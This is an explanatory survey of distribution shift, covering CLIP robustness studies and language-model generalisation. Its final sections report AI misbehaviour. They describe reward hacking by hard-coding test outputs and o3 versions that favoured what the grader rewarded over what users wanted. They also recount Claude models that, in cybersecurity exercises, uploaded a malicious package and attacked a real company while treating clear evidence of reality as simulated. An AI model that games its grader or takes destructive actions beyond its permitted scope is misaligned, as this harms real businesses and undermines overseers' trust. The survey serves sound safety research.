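Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built classifiers for this purpose in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by texture. Photographs preserve fine texture, while sketches, paintings and graphics simplify it. They trained classifiers on most of these labels and set strict thresholds, so that about 98% of the images selected for each category belonged there. They then found that at least 6.4% of the most heavily pruned dataset from the 2023 study was still renditions,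 compared with at least 7.9% before pruning, so most of the renditions had stayed.

Next they selected 57 million natural images and trained CLIP on those alone. For comparison, they trained CLIP on equally large datasets that included renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, because some tests of renditions contained ordinary photographs and vice versa. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests, in per cent.

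| Training data (57 million images each) | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| 44 million natural images, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on the random sample, but slightly more accurate on natural images. The random sample also contained many ambiguous images, such as collages, so the bottom row gives a closer comparison. Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a percentage point.

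Mayilvahanan and colleagues present this as a direct challenge to the 2023 conclusion. The earlier measurements still stand, but they support only the narrower claim that close matches to the test images explain little of CLIP's skill with renditions. Domain contamination, the presence of renditions of any kind in the training data, was the larger problem. It explains much of that skill, and the 2023 pruning hardly reduced it.

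The models still generalise to some extent, since an accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance on tests with hundreds of classes. Models trained on more natural images also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so models evidently learn something from photographs that carries over to drawings. But adding a few renditions helped more than adding a much larger number of photographs.

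The result concerns style and may not explain CLIP's robustness to other shifts. On ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNetV2, the models trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as those trained on ordinary LAION data. The researchers had not removed unusual viewpoints or backgrounds from the training images, so robustness on these tests could come from generalisation or from having seen similar images in training.

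It is also uncertain how far the result extends to larger datasets. The training sets ranged from 4 million to 57 million images. Throughout that range, models trained only on natural images were about 40% as accurate on most tests of renditions as models trained on random samples. This stability makes a similar result plausible at 400 million images, the size of CLIP's dataset and about seven times the largest training set. It is weaker evidence about datasets of several billion images, especially since all the CLIP models in the experiment had the same, fairly small design.

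The classifiers' estimates also complicate the result of Shi and colleagues, whose method assumes that ImageNet and LAION images are much closer to each other than to the shifted test images. If the estimates are right and roughly 8% to 14% of LAION images are renditions, a reference test drawn from LAION probably contains some too. A model that is good at renditions would then score higher on the reference test, and the plane would predict a higher score on renditions. The prediction may therefore already include part of the advantage that the measure was supposed to detect.

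### Distortions that are rare on the web

If web data already includes the styles in the standard tests, a test of unfamiliar images has to use other kinds of images. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues for more challenging tests of models such as CLIP for this reason. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) invented distortions that a web user would be unlikely to see.

The older benchmark, ImageNet-C, adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts to ImageNet photographs. All of these are easy to find in LAION, and modern models' accuracy on ImageNet-C declines only slightly as the distortions get stronger. LAION-C uses six stranger ones:

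- Mosaic rebuilds the photograph from small pictures of matching colour.
- Glitched shifts strips of the image sideways and separates its colours.
- Vertical lines redraws the image as short, bent line segments.
- Luminance checkerboard makes alternate squares much lighter or darker.
- Geometric shapes covers the image with circles, stars and other figures.
- Stickers covers it with patches cut from other photographs.

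Each distortion has five strengths, and the test asks for one of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat or chair. Li and colleagues tested 58 models and 19 people. The participants saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a class. The table shows percentage accuracy averaged over the five strengths. Guessing would give about 6%. EVA-G had the highest overall score, and GPT-4o was OpenAI's flagship model at the time of the study. The "best person" row shows the highest score by any participant on each distortion.

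| | Overall | Mosaic | Glitched | Lines | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 19.9 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 42.8 | 65.1 | 45.4 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 |
| EVA-G | 67.5 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 |
| Average person | 47.0 | 50.8 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 |
| Best person | 55.2 | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 |

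Many models that do well on ordinary photographs did much worse on distorted ones. One large model, pretrained on two billion image-text pairs from LAION, scored 99.8% on undistorted photographs in the 16 classes but averaged 57.3% on the distorted ones. More data did not guarantee a better result, since a smaller model built on OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs, averaged 57.8%.

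A low score could mean that a distortion has destroyed the information needed to recognise the object. To rule this out, the researchers fine-tuned the large LAION model on 336,000 distorted training images. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, so much of the information was still there. This version was not included in the comparison with people. The leading models in that comparison had been fine-tuned on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but not on the distortions.

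Strong models lost 40 points to a new set of distortions, which is evidence against the claim that web-scale data put everything in distribution. But models also don't seem limited to the kinds of image they trained on, since the best of them matched or beat people on distortions that are very rare online. People kept a clear lead only on mosaics. On glitched images, the best person was half a point ahead of the best model, a relative of EVA-G.

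The evidence for generalisation is not conclusive, because it depends on how unfamiliar the distortions were to the models. Li and colleagues found that LAION-C is further from LAION than ImageNet-C is, on a standard measure of distance between image collections, but they did not search all the training data. The EVA models had also learned by filling in hidden parts of images, which may have prepared them for objects hidden by shapes or stickers. The strongest sticker distortion covers about 92% of the object, so the models probably relied on the background still visible. They also made different mistakes from people, so beating people on this test does not mean that they recognise objects the way people do.

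### Familiarity as a matter of degree

Most of these experiments treat a kind of image as either present in the training data or absent from it. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) instead measured how often each tested concept appeared in a model's training data. They studied 34 models, including ten CLIP models, and 4,029 concepts, mostly objects but also some activities, such as brushing teeth. They counted a training example towards a concept only if its caption mentioned the concept and an image-tagging model also detected it in the picture.

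CLIP's average accuracy on a concept rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the number of examples, n:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀ n.

Every tenfold increase in examples therefore adds about the same number of points, b. If going from 100 pictures of a bird to 1,000 adds b points, the next b points take another 9,000 pictures. The relationship persisted when the researchers removed the 50 million LAION images most similar to the test images, although accuracy fell substantially. It also appeared in models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions.

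The curve has no obvious point at which a concept becomes familiar. A bird with ten training pictures and a bird with ten thousand are both in the training data, but a model will usually recognise the second far more reliably. So in practice, being in distribution is a matter of degree. Over two-thirds of the concepts appeared at almost negligible rates, and concepts that were rare in one dataset tended to be rare in the others. Collecting more web data in the same way would therefore leave many of them relatively rare.

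To test such cases, Udandarao and colleagues collected 130,000 images of 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 of the CLIP models they tested did worse on these than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. Rarity may not be the only reason, because a wormsnake is also easy to confuse with other snakes. The gap narrowed among larger models, whose accuracy on the rare concepts rose about 1.6 times as fast as their accuracy on ImageNet.

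## Language models and the safety meaning of the term (to 2026)

Researchers could retest CLIP because LAION is public. Hardly anyone can do this with a leading language model, because its developer usually keeps the training data private. These models also learn from almost every kind of text, in several stages, so it is harder to say what "out of distribution" means for them.

### Whether the term is ill-defined

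The case that "OOD" is ill-defined for language models combines three premises, which do not all support the same conclusion.

One problem is that many developers do not disclose their training data. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a training distribution fully observable if a representative sample is available, partially observable if there are only summary statistics or an unrepresentative subset, and unobservable if there is no sample at all. Pretraining data often belong to the last two groups, so a detector that compares new inputs with training examples lacks a representative sample. But whether an input is OOD can still be well defined even if outsiders cannot find out. The developer can check, and so can anyone else for open models such as Olmo, whose developer publishes the training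 data.

Another premise is that the data cover almost everything. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, represents pretraining data as a mixture,

P = α₁P₁ + α₂P₂ + … + α_M P_M,

where each P is a source, such as news or computer code, and each α is its share. A broad mixture makes many later tasks less exotic, though Zhao adds that it is usually too opaque for anyone to state exactly which tasks it covers. If it did cover every kind of text, "OOD" would have a clear meaning and would simply never apply. This is the old hope that everything would be "effectively in-distribution", and the retests on images count against it. A source with a minute share is present in the mixture, but the model may have learned little from it. Combinations cause trouble too. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a medical question involves an unfamiliar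 group of patients, a recent guideline and a new format all at once.

The remaining premise is that a language model has no single training set. It pretrains on general text, then learns from examples of instructions and good responses, and then from human preferences or reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn reward more likely. "In distribution" is therefore incomplete unless it refers to a particular stage. This is a good objection to the unqualified phrase, but naming the stage resolves it.

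Researchers who accept some of these premises generally keep the term. For example, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) write in *At the Edge of Understanding* that true OOD datasets can be hard to define for massively pretrained language models, and then construct one for a smaller model.

### The claim that nearly everything is outside

The claim that broad coverage puts every input inside the training distribution seems to conflict with a geometrical argument that nearly every input falls outside it. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) treat each data item as a point in a space with one dimension for each number that describes the item. The convex hull of a training set is the set of all weighted averages of its points. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. The paper calls a new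 point inside the hull interpolation and one outside it extrapolation.

For N points drawn evenly from a d-dimensional ball, a theorem from 1988 gives the probability that a new point falls inside the hull. As d grows, this probability tends to

1 if N > 2^(d/2) / d, and 0 if N < 2^(d/2) / d.

The threshold is about 11 trillion points at d = 100 and about 6 × 10²⁷ at d = 200, though these figures are rough because the theorem concerns the limit. An ImageNet photograph in the study had 150,528 dimensions. The researchers also tried a network's internal description of each photograph, which has only 512 numbers. With ten of those numbers, chosen at random, 90% of the test images were inside the hull of the training images. The share fell to 26% with twenty numbers and 1% with thirty.

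These were ordinary test images, the kind that networks classify well, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull does not indicate how well a model will perform. Their result is a reason not to define OOD by the hull, and it does not support the idea that models constantly face damaging shifts.

A reply, *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022), points out that images have many dimensions but often lie on a lower-dimensional manifold, roughly a curved sheet within the larger space. Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated this, noting that even a one-dimensional curve can wind through many dimensions, in which case new points on it still tend to fall outside the hull. Such points can nevertheless be close to existing ones. If a thousand points are marked on a circle and another is added between two neighbours, the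 new point lies outside the polygon formed by the others but extremely close to two of them. For most purposes this closeness matters more than membership in the hull, which does not measure it. In the statistical sense, a fresh example from the same source is in distribution whether or not it falls inside the hull.

### Naming the stage, or building the case

Wang and colleagues make the training stage part of the definition. On one version, an input x is OOD for stage k if

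p_k(x) < τ_k,

where p_k(x) is the probability of x in that stage's data and τ_k is a chosen threshold. Their example is a coding request in an unusual format, which may be in distribution for pretraining but OOD for instruction tuning, the stage that uses examples of instructions and responses.

A user might paste in a message in the style of an old programmers' mailing list that describes a missing function and ends by wondering whether anyone has a patch. Pretraining data contain plenty of such messages, along with the code needed to write the function, but nearly all the instruction examples begin with something like "Write a function that…". The model might reply with another plausible message to the list, sympathising about the missing function, and never write any code. Wang and colleagues would class this as a failure to follow instructions, not a lack of knowledge. More pretraining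 on code would do little to fix it, while rewording the request or adding odd formats to the instruction examples might well help. By contrast, a plainly worded request about a software library released last week has a format familiar from instruction tuning, but the library is absent from pretraining, so the model needs the documentation.

The definition turns a vague question into several that have answers, but applying it raises three problems. Every long text has a tiny probability, so a fixed threshold would count long inputs as OOD just because of their length. An input also counts as OOD for the whole model only if it is OOD for a stage relevant to the task, and somebody has to judge which stages are relevant. Finally, if the data are secret, outsiders cannot calculate p_k(x).

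Suresh and colleagues avoided the secrecy by training their own model. They trained a small version of GPT-2, with 25 million parameters, from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. They expected the stories to contain no typos, so they could make text OOD by adding one typo to a chosen share of the words. The model read text one character at a time, so a typo could not also change how it divided the text into pieces.

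They then examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the model's internal activity as a combination of separate features. The number of active features rose almost steadily with the share of misspelt words, and was nearly 30% higher when every word had a typo. This is a clear example of graded distribution shift in a language model.

The same researchers added typos to the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. With typos in only 5% of words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini, and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano. Web text is full of typos, so training on them evidently does not make a model robust to them. It is less clear how much of the loss comes from unfamiliarity, since a typo can also remove information needed to answer the question. Oddly, GPT-4o mini lost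 about 7 points with typos in 5% of words, but only another 6 when the share rose to 75%.

A model can also sometimes handle an input that is new to its training data, so a list of what the data lack is a poor guide to what the model cannot do. A mathematical proof that nobody has yet written is in no training set, but a model might work it out if the data contain all the mathematics from which it follows. No model can work out yesterday's election result by reasoning from older text. Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction when they argue that no adjustment to a model can supply facts that are neither implied by its parameters nor contained in the data available during use. The model has to look such facts up.

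### From lower accuracy to wrong goals

Safety researchers have usually cared about distributional shift for reasons other than benchmark scores. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed it among five practical problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They imagined a cleaning robot that learned to work in an office and then used the same methods on a factory floor, where they might be dangerous. They worried that a system in an unfamiliar setting might make serious mistakes with full confidence, and they wanted it to recognise that its surroundings had changed and act more cautiously.

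The robot in this example fails because it does not know how to clean a factory safely. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes a failure in which the agent keeps its skills. The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles expertly, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and getting to the end had earned the same reward throughout training, so training did not favour the intended goal. This kind of failure, in which a model remains capable under distribution shift but pursues the wrong goal, is called goal misgeneralisation.

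The cause resembles the accidental patterns that mislead image classifiers, with the coin always on the right just as a cat might always be indoors. The remedy is similar too, since placing the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels made the agent much more likely to collect it. The consequences differ, however. More skill would help an agent that falls into a pit, but would only get one that runs past the coin to the wrong place faster. Both agents score zero, so a robustness measure based on the score alone does not distinguish between them.

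Predicting which goal an agent will acquire is still difficult. Brown and Young (2026) wrote *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* because the field lacked a principled account of how an agent's training history shapes its behaviour in new settings. They studied agents trained on one or more tasks in sequence, using over 100 training sequences and more than 250 environments not used in training.

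### Whether familiarity makes a model safe

Even if pretraining covered every kind of text, the model would not necessarily behave well on all of it. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, including fraud, abuse and malicious code. Training on thousands of phishing emails makes a model better at predicting them, and therefore at writing them, but does not teach it to refuse to write them.

Developers teach refusal, honesty and other wanted behaviour mostly in post-training. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training raises the language model's reward while keeping it near a reference model, usually the product of instruction tuning. Zhao derives the ideal result of this procedure:

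π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

Here π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference model gives answer y to prompt x, r(x, y) is the reward, β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and β is 1, the one with a reward 2 points higher becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. Pretraining affects the result through π_ref, but in this example the difference between the two answers comes entirely from r.

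The reward model learned r from a limited set of comparisons, and it can be badly wrong about answers unlike those that people compared, even if similar text was common in pretraining. Such errors become more likely as the language model is trained, because training changes the answers it gives. Zhao gives the example of raters who prefer detailed answers because the short ones leave out important qualifications. The reward model may learn to reward length, and the language model may then learn to pad its answers.

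In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) found that safety classifiers often missed kinds of failure left out of their safety training, even though at least some of those kinds had appeared in the underlying models' pretraining. In image recognition, CLIP similarly became less robust after researchers fitted a classifier to ImageNet. In both cases, a narrow later stage of training governed how the model used its broad earlier learning.

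Narrow post-training can still have wide effects beyond the data it uses, and some of them are good. In 2026 OpenAI reported mixing a small amount of data about beneficial traits into a broader reinforcement-learning run. The model became more truthful, transparent and open to correction, and it improved on dozens of separate evaluations of behaviours such as deception and giving harmful advice.

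Unwanted traits can spread too. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives a formula, borrowed from evolutionary biology, for the change that one training step makes to the average level of a trait:

change in average trait = Cov(ω, t).

Here t measures how strongly an output shows the trait, and ω measures how much the step raises or lowers that output's probability. Suppose that half of a model's answers are flattering and that the reward depends only on whether an answer is correct. If the flattering answers are correct more often, a step might multiply their probability by 1.2 and the probability of the others by 0.8. The covariance is then 0.1, and the share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 60%, even though the reward does not depend on flattery.

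### When more variety may not help

More varied training data was the best remedy for distribution shift with images, but it may worsen the goals of language models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

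*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward-hacking. A model hacks its reward if it scores highly through actions its designers did not intend. It seeks reward if it reasons about what will score highly and acts on the answer. A reward-seeking model may therefore behave exactly as its designers intended. For example, it might notice that it could pass a programming test by hard-coding the expected outputs, judge that a grader would probably catch this, and solve the problem properly instead.

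Training in more varied environments could favor reward-seeking. If all 100,000 training attempts take place in one environment, a habit suited to it benefits from every attempt. If they are spread over 1,000 environments, each local habit benefits from only about 100 attempts, while the strategy of working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in all 100,000. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate by the end of training even when it starts out very improbable. On a log-log plot of variety against reward-seeking's initial probability, the boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is nearly a straight line.

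This is a form of the CoinRun problem that extra environments do not solve. Moving the coin worked there because it separated the two goals. "Do the task well" and "satisfy the grader" earn the same reward wherever the grader judges correctly, so adding more environments where it does will not separate them.

The evidence from real models is thin and mixed. In July 2026 researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run, taught each that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another, and found that later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, vigji (2026) reported trying to repeat the experiment with the open model Olmo 3 and not finding the effect. One failed repetition on a different model does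 not overturn the original result, but it suggests that the effect is not universal. Neither experiment tests the prediction about variety, because both compared amounts of training.

Shift can also occur outside the text that a model receives at the start. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had instructions to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The testers had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the real internet open. One reading is that the shift was in the models' environment more than in the prompt, which was much like the prompt for any such exercise. A command that was harmless in a simulation could now damage a real business, and a check of the prompt alone would have found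 nothing wrong.

The details complicate this reading, because the models had evidence of the difference. Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, had clear evidence that the internet was real but kept describing it as simulated. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to fresh copies of the model, one piece at a time and without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. The company then reran the incident from various points with stronger hints that the system was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly identified its target as a real company but attacked anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise.

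Anthropic describes these failures as biased reasoning and recklessness, not as ignorance of an unfamiliar situation. Unfamiliarity may still have contributed, since the company had never run a test that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic found no single root cause in its training data, but adding more alignment environments to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test not included in training.
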